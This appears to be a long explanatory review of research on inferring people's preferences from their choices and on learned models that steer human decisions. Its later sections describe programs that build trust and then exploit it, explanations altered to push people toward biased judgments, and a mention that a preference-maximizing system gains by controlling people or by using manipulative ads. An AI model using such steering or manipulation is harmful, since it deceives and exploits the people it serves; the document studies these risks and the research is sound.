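Simulations cover only the errors that somebody thought to simulate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically how far behavior can depart from a system's assumption before the system's conclusions become unreliable. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behavior. They gave the system unlimited observations, so the wrong human model was the only source of error. The table shows their main results.

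| Assumption about the person | What the system needs to get right | Mismatches it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | The best course of action | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The best course of action | Any, if the best action in each situation is also the most common |
| Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of every course of action | A wrong β only |
| Seeks reward while acting as randomly as possible | The ranking of every course of action | A wrong weight on randomness only |

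The condition in the second row allows people to depart from the Boltzmann formula in any way, as long as they do the best thing more often than anything else. A wrong β did so much damage after one choice, but it is harmless here because, with unlimited observations, the customer's correct choices eventually outnumber the slips. The short-sighted walker doesn't meet the condition, and neither do people judging the Linda problem, because their most common answer is wrong.

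People who are still learning a task pose a related problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who knows only that a person's choices get closer to the best ones with practice. The observer can infer which action the person prefers in each situation, but in general nothing else about their preferences. Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice restores guarantees on the size of the error. However, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, so the model doesn't really describe someone with limited reasoning.

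None of the assumptions in the table tolerates a wrong discount factor, the number that sets how much a future reward counts compared with an immediate one. Even a nearly correct discount factor may not lead to nearly correct conclusions, as Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). In 2023, they had expected that it would.

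Here is an example based on the idea behind their proof. A training course takes 900 points of effort from someone now and gives them 1,000 points next month, while skipping it gives them 5 points now. On reflection, they think next month's points should count for 91% of today's, so the course is worth 0.91 × 1,000 − 900 = 10 points and they should take it. But they are slightly impatient and act as if next month's points counted for 90%. The course then looks worth 0.90 × 1,000 − 900 = 0 points, and they skip it. A system that assumes they choose by the 91% figure will infer from their choice that they are better off without the course.

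The loss from this mistake has no upper limit. If the course requires 90,000 points and returns 100,000, the impatient person still skips it, although it is now worth 1,000 points to them. A smaller error in the discount factor would cause the same loss with larger amounts. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two sets of preferences on a scale from 0, where they rank every course of action the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated preferences usually score about 0.5. They prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, it is impossible to guarantee a difference below 0.5.

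The same is true if the system is wrong about what a person's actions lead to. Suppose someone on slippery ice tries to step right, and is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. They might value these three moves at 1 point each, or at −1, 2 and 2. The average is 1 point either way, so they would behave the same in both cases. A system that assumes the floor is dry, and so that every step goes straight, can't determine whether the person likes or dislikes moving straight right.

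### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about some of the same mistakes, even though they proved that tiny biases can cause huge errors. In their example, people choose a number between 0 and 1, and the system tries to infer which end they like. People with one extreme preference are far more likely than the system expects to choose numbers inside a tiny interval. The interval is so narrow that the system's predictions are still almost perfect overall. But a choice inside it is overwhelming evidence of the extreme preference, and the system treats it like any other choice.

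To get this result, Hong and colleagues placed the interval exactly where the observed choice was, which they think is unlikely to happen by chance. Their main theorem leaves such cases out. It says that

average squared error in the inferred preferences ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c is larger when a change in what people want has a clearer effect on what they do. If a better human model halves D, the limit on the error halves too.

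The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that making an option more valuable to someone must never make them less likely to choose it. If a person prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, improving the chocolate shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Many plausible biases seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it.

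They also calculated an upper limit on D for a system that assumes the wrong discount factor. The limit is proportional to the size of the mistake, but it can be too loose to be useful. For discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, four possible actions and rewards of at most 1 point, it shows only that D is below 8.9, when even a system that assumed people act completely at random would have a D of at most 1.4.

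These results appear to conflict with Skalse and Abate's because the two papers make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of preferences fits the person's behavior best, and in their experiments the system had only one number to learn. Skalse and Abate allow any reward at any step. This makes the training-course example possible, because a large loss now and a large gain later can nearly cancel out, so the person's behavior reveals little about either one.

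The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between a person's true rewards and the inferred ones. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be misleading. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by 100 makes the distance large but doesn't change what the person should do. Someone who very slightly likes tea and someone who very slightly dislikes it assign tea almost the same reward but want opposite things.

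An approximate model of human behavior is therefore probably good enough for a system that already knows roughly what a person might want, such as the few places they might be heading to, but not reliably so for a system that has to learn the value of everything from behavior alone. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible preferences could avoid some of their negative results, but this requires the person's true preferences to be among those the designer allowed.

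### Options the person never saw

A system can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shop sells an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer bag with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy bag and buys it. A system that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

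Suppose the system starts at 50% that the shopper would prefer the flashy bag, and the bag they prefer is worth 2 points more to them than the other. If the system correctly assumes that they saw only one bag, the purchase is no evidence of their preference and the probability stays at 50%. If it wrongly assumes that they saw both, then with β = 1 the probability rises to 88%. A higher β would make the mistake worse.

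The system can even infer the opposite of the truth. For example, the shopper might see two overpriced bags, at $6 and $8, and buy the $6 one to save money. If the system assumes they were choosing between the $6 bag and a $3 one, it will infer that they like to pay more. This happens when the person's choice is the worst of the options the system assumes they had.

Freedman and colleagues simulated these situations with routes across grids containing lava. They measured how many points the system lost by using the wrong list of routes instead of the right one. When the best route was on both the person's list and the system's, the average loss was about zero, even though each list had routes the other lacked. When the system's list contained all of the person's routes plus a better one they hadn't considered, the average loss was 0.23 points. When the system's list contained a better route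 but left out some the person had considered, the average loss was 2.06 points, and one case reached 24.7.

They suggest that designers should err toward assuming the person considered more options, because the worst errors happen only when the system leaves out an option the person considered. But the peanut example shows that a longer list has its own risks. Comparisons of chatbot answers largely avoid the problem because the two answers shown to the rater are recorded, although the rater may not have read both carefully.

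### What happens with real people

The experiments with real people have been fairly reassuring so far. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and had a system infer the pad's position from how they flew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a system that assumed near-perfect piloting put the pad in the wrong place. The system's error fell steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate.

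Neither this experiment nor Ghosal and colleagues' study of seven people produced the huge errors that the theory allows. But both gave the system very few things to learn, which makes those errors less likely. The two studies therefore can't show what would happen to a system that had to learn a person's preferences about everything in their life.

Chatbot training is closer to that case, and the evidence there is more worrying. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two collections of human ratings leaned in a particular direction. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Removing them also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been random, the averages should have stayed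 about the same. The result doesn't prove that the remaining ratings are closer to what people want, because inconsistent raters may also hold different opinions.

Developers who collect only one rating for each pair of answers can't easily detect this problem. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) points out that collecting a single rating makes sense only if the preference would be the same no matter who the rater was or how the question was asked.

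Horter and colleagues tested a better model of human rationality for this kind of training. For each comparison, another language model estimated how likely the chosen answer was to reflect a known bias, and the system used a lower β when that seemed likely. Biased answers won three-quarters of the comparisons in their data, but the correct answer still gets the higher score if β for the comparisons that favor the biased answer is less than a third of β for the others.

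| Chat model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with β = 1 for every comparison | 1.8% |
| Trained with a separate β for each comparison | 67.6% |

Training with β set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every comparison failed about as badly as training with β set to 1. Skalse and Abate's results would lead us to expect this, because changing β everywhere rescales the scores but the more popular answer still scores higher.

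The experiment shows that shared errors can do a lot of damage and that a better human model can repair much of it. However, Horter and colleagues constructed the preferences from test questions with known biases instead of collecting them from raters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a real chatbot would improve. The method also depends on the judging model recognizing the bias. Compared with using β = 1, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the model detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types it detected less than 55% of the time.

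## How can a system tell a mistake from a preference?

Horter and colleagues could mark some answers as biased because their test questions had correct answers. Most everyday choices have no answer key, so nobody can look up whether watching videos on a phone until one in the morning was a mistake.

Suppose a man finishes a video at half past midnight. On nights like this, he watches another 80% of the time. By the logit formula with a precision of 1, he acts as if the next video were worth ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 points more than sleep. Perhaps he enjoys the videos that much. Perhaps he has poor self-control, and would say on reflection that sleep is worth 1 point more, but the pull of the moment adds 2.39 points to the video. Or perhaps he thinks it is only half past eleven, and so underrates the sleep he is losing.

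| Explanation | Video's real advantage over sleep | Pull of the moment | Error about the time | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He enjoys it | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| He has poor self-control | −1 | 2.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| He misjudges the time | −1 | 0 | 2.39 | 1.39 |

Every row predicts that he will watch another video 80% of the time, so a year of data from similar nights wouldn't show which row is correct. But each row calls for a different kind of help: more videos like these, a way to lock the app, or a clock on the screen.

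A system that assumes he enjoys the videos will never find evidence against that assumption in such data. An analyst can always fit the behavior perfectly by setting the value of each action to the logarithm of its probability (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Here that gives −0.22 for the video and −1.61 for sleep, the same gap of 1.39. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that he wants to be watching.

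### Why more data and simpler explanations don't settle it

Observing him in other situations doesn't settle the question. If he stops as soon as a clock appears on the screen, he had probably misjudged the time. But nothing he does rules out the implausible explanation that he likes videos when no clock is showing and dislikes them when one is.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by two things: R, what the person wants, and p, a "planner" that turns wants into behavior and contains all of the person's reasoning flaws. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, the pair fits when

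p(R) = π.

Any behavior is compatible with any set of wants, because some possible planner ignores the wants and always produces that behavior. So even a complete record of what the man would do in every situation couldn't rule out that he only wants to grow turnips and is very bad at pursuing that goal.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest:

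- The man wants nothing and acts out fixed habits.
- He wants exactly what he does at every moment and never errs.
- He wants the opposite of what he does at every moment and always errs.

Each of these pairs needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of his behavior. No pair that fits his behavior can be much shorter than that description, because running its planner on its wants produces the behavior.

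Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior can't distinguish what they want from its exact opposite. Each explanation pairs a set of preferences with a planner that turns them into actions. For any pair that fits the behavior, reversing the preferences and using a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever it is given produces the same behavior, and the program is hardly any longer.

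Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. For example, it would have to specify why seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results also depend on the programming language, since somebody could contrive one in which the right pair is the shortest.

People nonetheless judge each other's wants and errors every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that nobody could learn from behavior alone. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as reasonable behavior. An AI system needs such assumptions too. A designer who treats people as Boltzmann-rational already assumes that people want whatever they choose most often. Researchers have proposed several assumptions, and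 the practical question is which are better.

### Asking the person

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the idea that nudges should help people as those people themselves judge it. They call a decision bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The most direct way to apply this standard is to ask the man the next morning about his decision. If he says he had no idea it was so late, he probably misjudged the time.

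The man's answer is useful evidence, but it can change for poor reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values, and another in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Asking in the morning can also skew his answer, because by then he is tired and the fun is over. A system could ask at different times and in different words, and give the answers more weight when they agree.

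### Choices made calmly or in advance

Another approach is to trust the choices people make when they are calm. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a 1998 field experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks, such as Mars bars, than workers who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the time of day distorted some workers' choices. But the experiment can't show whether the hungry workers overvalued the unhealthy snacks or the others undervalued them.

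Choices about the future raise the same difficulty. Suppose the man sets his app at noon to lock at 11:30 p.m., and then unlocks it at 11:31. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider conflicts of this kind. Some people would trust the noon choice because he made it away from temptation, while others would trust the night choice because only then could he fully appreciate what he was giving up. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't settle which one to trust. Asking him which choice should count doesn't help, because he would have to answer in advance, and his answer would be another choice made away from temptation.

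They propose a cautious rule instead: option x is better for a person than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. This rule never ranks another available option above the one the person picked, but it often gives no answer. The man sometimes watches another video and sometimes goes to sleep, so the rule can't rank the two.

To draw more conclusions about what people prefer, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that a person makes while misunderstanding the options and that conflicts with what they choose when they understand them.

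This definition works well if the man misjudged the time. A system can show him a clock and go by what he chooses then. Poor self-control is a harder case, because he knows what he is choosing. For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel rely on evidence from neuroscience that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. A video app would need comparable evidence before it could discount what its users choose at night.

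### Known biases and experiments

If psychologists have already measured a bias, a system could try to correct for it. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor uses the patient's answers to an earlier survey to estimate how much the patient distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses, and removes those distortions before choosing.

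Correcting a bias is easy when there is an obvious right answer. Some energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, and a customer who pays more for it has made a mistake. But with many known biases, there is no right answer. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. People feel losses more than equal gains, which can explain the gap but doesn't show which price is the mistake.

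The scrolling example has the same problem. To subtract 2.39 points for the pull of the moment, the system would need information about what the man would want without that pull, which is what it was meant to infer.

A system can also run experiments. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how often each one works. Suppose the user notices only half of the good results, so that an option that works 80% of the time seems to work 40% of the time. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really works 40% of the time. An observer who sees only the two users' choices can do no better than guess which user is biased, no matter how many choices each one makes.

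Confirmation bias, the tendency to dismiss evidence against what one already believes, is easier to detect by experiment. The observer makes the user's favorite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The test can't detect a user who misses half of the good results, because that user sees a run of failures just as anyone else would. It also requires giving people bad results on purpose, which would be hard to justify outside a simulation. Adding a clock or a short pause is a gentler experiment.

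### Is there a rational self to find?

All of these methods assume that there is a true preference underneath the errors. Infante and colleagues doubt that there always is one. They imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, whoever runs the cafeteria should find out what Joe would choose if he had no limitations. So Infante and colleagues imagine "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and perfect self-control.

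SuperReasoner knows everything about how the cake and the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy them. But these facts may not make either one better overall. If they don't, he may still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and taking it would break no rule of reasoning. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria to discover. Infante and colleagues say that many economists wrongly picture people as having an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

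*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for true preferences without assuming an ideal reasoner inside the person. It relies instead on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the implausible psychology, but there can be many ways to make inconsistent choices consistent. Valuing a mug at either $3.12 or $7.12 could be part of a consistent set of preferences, so someone still has to decide between them.

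The objection is much stronger for the cake example than for energy bills. A system that always produces a "true preference" for each user will sometimes make one up. Infante and colleagues suggest respecting people's choices without claiming to know what lies behind them, for example by judging policies on the opportunities they give people.

### The cost of each error

A system that treats every choice as a preference cannot recognize that it is exploiting anyone. It will count every hour the man spends on the app as a benefit to him. It can also create the evidence it relies on. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system could show people manipulative ads and then conclude from their purchases that they like the product.

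A system that interprets much of what people do as mistakes has a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system trying to maximize what a person wants expects to do better by taking control of the person's behavior if it believes the person is less than fully rational. They acknowledge that their mathematics has no term for self-determination.

How sure a system needs to be that something is a mistake depends on what it plans to do about it. Suppose the man is about to start another video. If this is a mistake, he gains 1 point by being forced to stop. If he enjoys the videos, he loses 1.39 points. Forcing him to stop is worthwhile on average only if the probability of a mistake is above 58%, even if losing control of his own phone does him no harm. Suppose instead that the app pauses and asks whether he wants to continue. He loses 0.1 points from the interruption either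 way. He has a 50% chance of stopping if he is making a mistake, and he keeps watching if he isn't. The pause is worthwhile on average if the probability of a mistake is above 20%.

### A feed that can't tell chips from salad

Recommendation systems face this problem constantly because they have a lot of data on what people watch and very little on whether people are glad they watched it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these systems to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

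In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item in a feed, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing more from the feed. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, and then the user goes on to the next item regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". If an item is worth v on average while the thoughtful self is still interested, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere, then for a user who visits the feed at all,

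average items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The table uses v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

As the feed's moreishness rises, the user watches more and benefits less. When moreishness exceeds 0.8, the thoughtful self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximizes viewing always leaves the user with no benefit.

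A platform could also reach six items by making the feed interesting for longer. With p = 0 and q = 5/6, the user again watches six items on average but gains 12 points. A platform that looks only at average viewing can't tell these two feeds apart. The platform in this example aims to make users happy, not to earn advertising money, so the harm comes entirely from its model of users. A browser add-on that reordered the feed for the user's benefit would make the same mistake if it learned only from what the user watched.

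Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule would not support it. With that assumption, a platform can learn a lot from a little extra data. It could ask users how much they had meant to watch. If a user meant to watch two items and watched six, four were unwanted, and p/(1 − p) = 4 gives p = 0.8. It could insert breaks, since users who are merely hooked will often leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. Or it could turn on autoplay and see what people watch more of. If viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

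These measurements are better for diagnosing a feed than as targets. A user who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing, and content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an item rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + 2p. The user's benefit is then highest at p = 0.5, where it is 5 points with an average of one unwanted item per session. Setting p to 0 would eliminate unwanted viewing but reduce the user's benefit to 4 points.

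## Can a learned model of human choice steer real people?

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feed keeps people watching after it has stopped benefiting them because its designers misunderstand them. Other researchers have built programs that steer people on purpose and tested these programs on paid participants. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) developed a general method for doing this that requires records of people's choices but no theory of how they choose.

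### Practicing on an imitation

The method starts with records of people doing a task while nobody tries to influence them. A small neural network learns from these records to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and the rewards that followed. Reinforcement learning then trains a steering program, which controls the information or rewards the network receives, to get the network to make the choices the designer wants. This training needs hundreds of thousands of steps, which would take far too long with real people.

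Finally, the program interacts with real people. The imitation keeps running in the background, updating its summary of the person after every choice, and the program uses that summary to decide what to do next.

In one task, people chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. A smiley face, worth one cent, appeared whenever their choice paid off. Before each choice, the program decided whether the left square, the right square, both or neither would pay. It had to give each square exactly 25 rewards, so neither was better overall. Its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. The model of human choice had learned from 484 people. When 157 new people faced the program, they chose the target 70% of the time.

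The program did this by controlling which rewards people found. People saw only the outcome of the square they picked, so they never learned about a reward on the other one. In simulated sessions, the program began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the imitation was choosing the target regularly, the program used up the other square's rewards when the imitation was unlikely to pick it. If the imitation moved away from the target, the program briefly rewarded the target more often to bring it back.

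Suppose someone gets 20 rewards from 70 picks of the target and only 3 from 30 picks of the other square. They see the target give a reward 29% of the time and the other square 10%, although each does so 25% of the time. Preferring the target is reasonable given that evidence. The steering therefore depends less on faulty reasoning than on the program's control over which evidence people see.

Another task tested attention. People saw 350 symbols and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90% of them, and hold back for the rare kind. The program controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and could not see the person's responses. It spread the rare symbols across the session but put more of them toward the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

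That effect is small, about two extra errors in 350 trials. The random-order figure comes from the 770 people whose data trained the imitation, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a bare task.

### Building trust, then withholding repayment

The third experiment gave the same method two different goals. It used a ten-round trust game between an investor and a trustee. In each round the investor receives 20 units and can send any part of them, I, to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns a share r of it. The round then pays

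investor: 20 − I + 3rI,

trustee: 3I(1 − r).

An investor who sends 10 of their 20 units and gets back a third of the tripled amount ends the round with 20, and so does the trustee. If the investor sends all 20 and gets back half of the tripled amount, each ends with 30. Trust can therefore benefit both players, but the trustee earns the most in any single round by returning nothing.

Real people played the investor, and the program played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues first trained the imitation on games between 232 people and a trustee who repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment. The researchers then trained two programs against that same imitation, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

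The profit program built trust before exploiting it. In the early rounds it returned up to 75% of what it received, even when the investment was small. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The early repayments cost little compared with what they can bring in. If an investor sends 4 units, the trustee receives 12, and a 75% repayment returns 9. If that persuades the investor to send all 20 units later, a trustee who returns nothing keeps 60.

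The fairness program was generous early on too, because it could equalize earnings only if people invested enough. An investor who sends less than 5 units finishes the round ahead even if the trustee returns nothing. Once investments had grown, the program repaid in proportion to them, returning about 30% when people invested around half of their units.

Both programs achieved their goals with real people. The profit program, which 209 people faced, earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fairness program. The fairness program, which 155 people faced, left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two. Investors couldn't have told the two programs apart by their early generosity alone. Both programs used the same human model, so the difference in how people fared came from the programs' goals.

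### Fitting the program to the wrong learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested what happens when the program has practiced against the wrong kind of learner. They used Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q of what each option pays and updates it after each try:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q).

With a learning rate (α) of 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a reward of 1 and falls to 0.4 after no reward. The learner usually picks the option with the higher estimate. Researchers often use this algorithm to model human choice, but a simple Q-learner doesn't detect patterns or tend to alternate between options.

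Researchers trained one steering program against a model imitating people and another against a model imitating Q-learners, then swapped the programs. The table shows how often each opponent chose the target in the two-square task.

| Program practiced against | Program then faced | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | The same imitation | 76.4% |
| Imitation of people | Real people | 70% |
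| Imitation of people | Imitation of Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Imitation of Q-learners | The same imitation | 73.8% |
| Imitation of Q-learners | Imitation of people | 58.1% |

Since 50% means no influence, the program trained for people lost about 80% of its effect when it faced the wrong learner, and the program trained for Q-learners lost about two-thirds. The two programs had learned different tactics. Against a Q-learner, a few early rewards on the target kept its estimated value higher than the other square's for half the session. The program for people relied on habits that Q-learners lack. For example, some simulated people would try the other square once, find nothing and return to the target on the next trial, so the program put a reward on the other square just then.

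The swapped programs faced only simulated learners, so the 55% and 58% don't show how well a badly fitted program would steer real people. There is some evidence from people that accuracy matters. In an experiment with 25 teams, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025, *Learning to Lie*) found that an assistant with a learned model of its teammates' trust could lower the team's score, and that a more accurate model did more damage.

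Even the right imitation somewhat overestimated how often people would choose the target, predicting 76.4% when the actual rate was 70%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people whose choices trained the imitation may have differed from those who faced the program. They also point out a general weakness of the method. The steering program may push people into situations that are rare in the ordinary sessions the imitation learns from, and its predictions are less reliable in those situations.

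### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-square task came from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether quantitative models of choice steer people better than psychological rules of thumb, such as the rule that first impressions last. They called the use of models "choice engineering" and the use of rules of thumb "choice architecture".

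Academic teams submitted ways of distributing the 25 rewards on each side over 100 choices, and the entry that drew the most choices to the target won. The contest had a static track, in which teams fixed the whole schedule in advance, and a dynamic track, in which a program could respond to each choice the person made. Teams also had to explain whether they had used a model or a principle. Each of the 3,521 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, faced one entry. The organizers assigned more participants to the entries that were doing better so they could tell which of the leading entries was best.

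A model is useful here because there are about 6 × 10^46 possible static schedules, too many to try on people, but a computer can search for one that works well on a model. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, steering worked better with the right model. When the simulated person was a Q-learner, a static schedule designed for Q-learners drew 64% of choices to the target. A simple schedule that put the target's rewards first and the other side's last drew 55%, and a schedule designed for a different model, CATIE, drew only 53%. In the dynamic track, the figures were 70% with the right model and 52% with the wrong one.

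Real people turned out to be closer to CATIE, a model that combines tendencies called contingent average, trend, inertia (repeating the last choice) and exploration. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule was based on CATIE and significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or intuition alone. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach in their task.

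That conclusion fits the static track, but the margin there was small. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) compare their own entries with the leading static schedule in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, and their figures imply that that schedule drew about 65% of choices to the target. *Behind RaCaS*, a competitor's account, reports that the team's best intuitive schedule drew about 64%, not significantly different from the winner. The team's schedule put the target's rewards early and the other side's rewards right after a win on the target, on the theory that people rarely switch just after winning and so would miss them.

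RaCaS, a program by Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem, won the dynamic track using a psychological principle. The pair had noticed colleagues saying they had figured out the logic of the task, and suspected that people enjoy finding a pattern. RaCaS therefore rewarded every second choice of the target side at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, before shortening the gaps again. If a person tried the other side, the pattern stopped until they came back. RaCaS drew 69.8% of choices to the target, more than any other entry in either track. Its two slightly different versions drew 70.4% and 69.2%, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky group of participants.

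People also earned less under RaCaS, averaging about 25 cents, compared with 28 to 31 cents under the other entries. Someone who clicks at random averages 25 cents under any schedule that follows the rules. Many of the rewards that people missed under RaCaS were on the other side near the end of the session, when those who had stuck with the pattern had stopped checking there.

RaCaS had nearly the same effect as Dezfouli and colleagues' neural network in the same task, with the same rule of 25 rewards per side. So a program can steer people without a detailed model of human choice if it has one correct insight about them and can react to what each person does. Models and principles also overlap, because CATIE combines psychological tendencies written as formulas. The advantage of a learned model is that it can find such tendencies in data without anyone having to think of them first.

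### Changing the explanation but not the advice

In the tasks so far, a program controlled rewards or timing. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (NeurIPS 2024), Li and Yin let a program control only how an AI system explained its advice. People made yes-or-no judgments with the system's help in four tasks: whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, whether a text is biased, and whether a text is toxic.

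The system gave its prediction and a score for each feature of the case, showing how strongly that feature supposedly counted for or against the prediction. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, normally calculate these scores from the system's behavior. Li and Yin first recorded how 42 to 80 people per task responded to such explanations. They then trained a small neural network, H, to predict a person's decision from the case x, the system's prediction y and the explanation e. For each new case, a program searched for the explanation e′ that made

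H(x, y, e′)

as close as possible to a chosen decision. The scores in e′ still had to add up to support the system's prediction.

For example, suppose the system predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000. An ordinary explanation might give +0.5 for her occupation, +0.3 for her working hours and −0.2 for her age. A program meant to make people reject the prediction could show +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4 instead. The total now barely supports the prediction, and her age stands out as a reason to doubt it.

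Li and Yin tested the method for a harmful purpose and a helpful one, with nearly 1,200 people across the four tasks. The harmful version pushed people to judge that men earn more than $50,000 and women don't, and that black defendants will reoffend and white defendants won't. It used similar group targets in the two text tasks. In the income and reoffending tasks, the gap between the groups' rates of false positives, such as wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend, was significantly wider than with ordinary explanations. In the biased-text task, the gap in false negatives was significantly wider. The evidence for a wider gap was weaker in the toxicity task.

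The helpful version pushed people toward the answer most likely to be right. It significantly improved accuracy in every task except toxicity, where people given ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

The program needed more information to help people than to harm them. It could push them toward bias using only the group each case belonged to, but pushing them toward the right answer required a better estimate of that answer than people or the AI system could provide alone. Li and Yin produced this estimate by statistically combining the system's predictions with judgments that people had made without help.

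The model of human behavior didn't have to be very good for either purpose. It correctly predicted 65% to 79% of people's decisions, depending on the task. Even in the biased-text task, where it did worst, using it made people's decisions significantly more accurate in one version and more unfair in the other.

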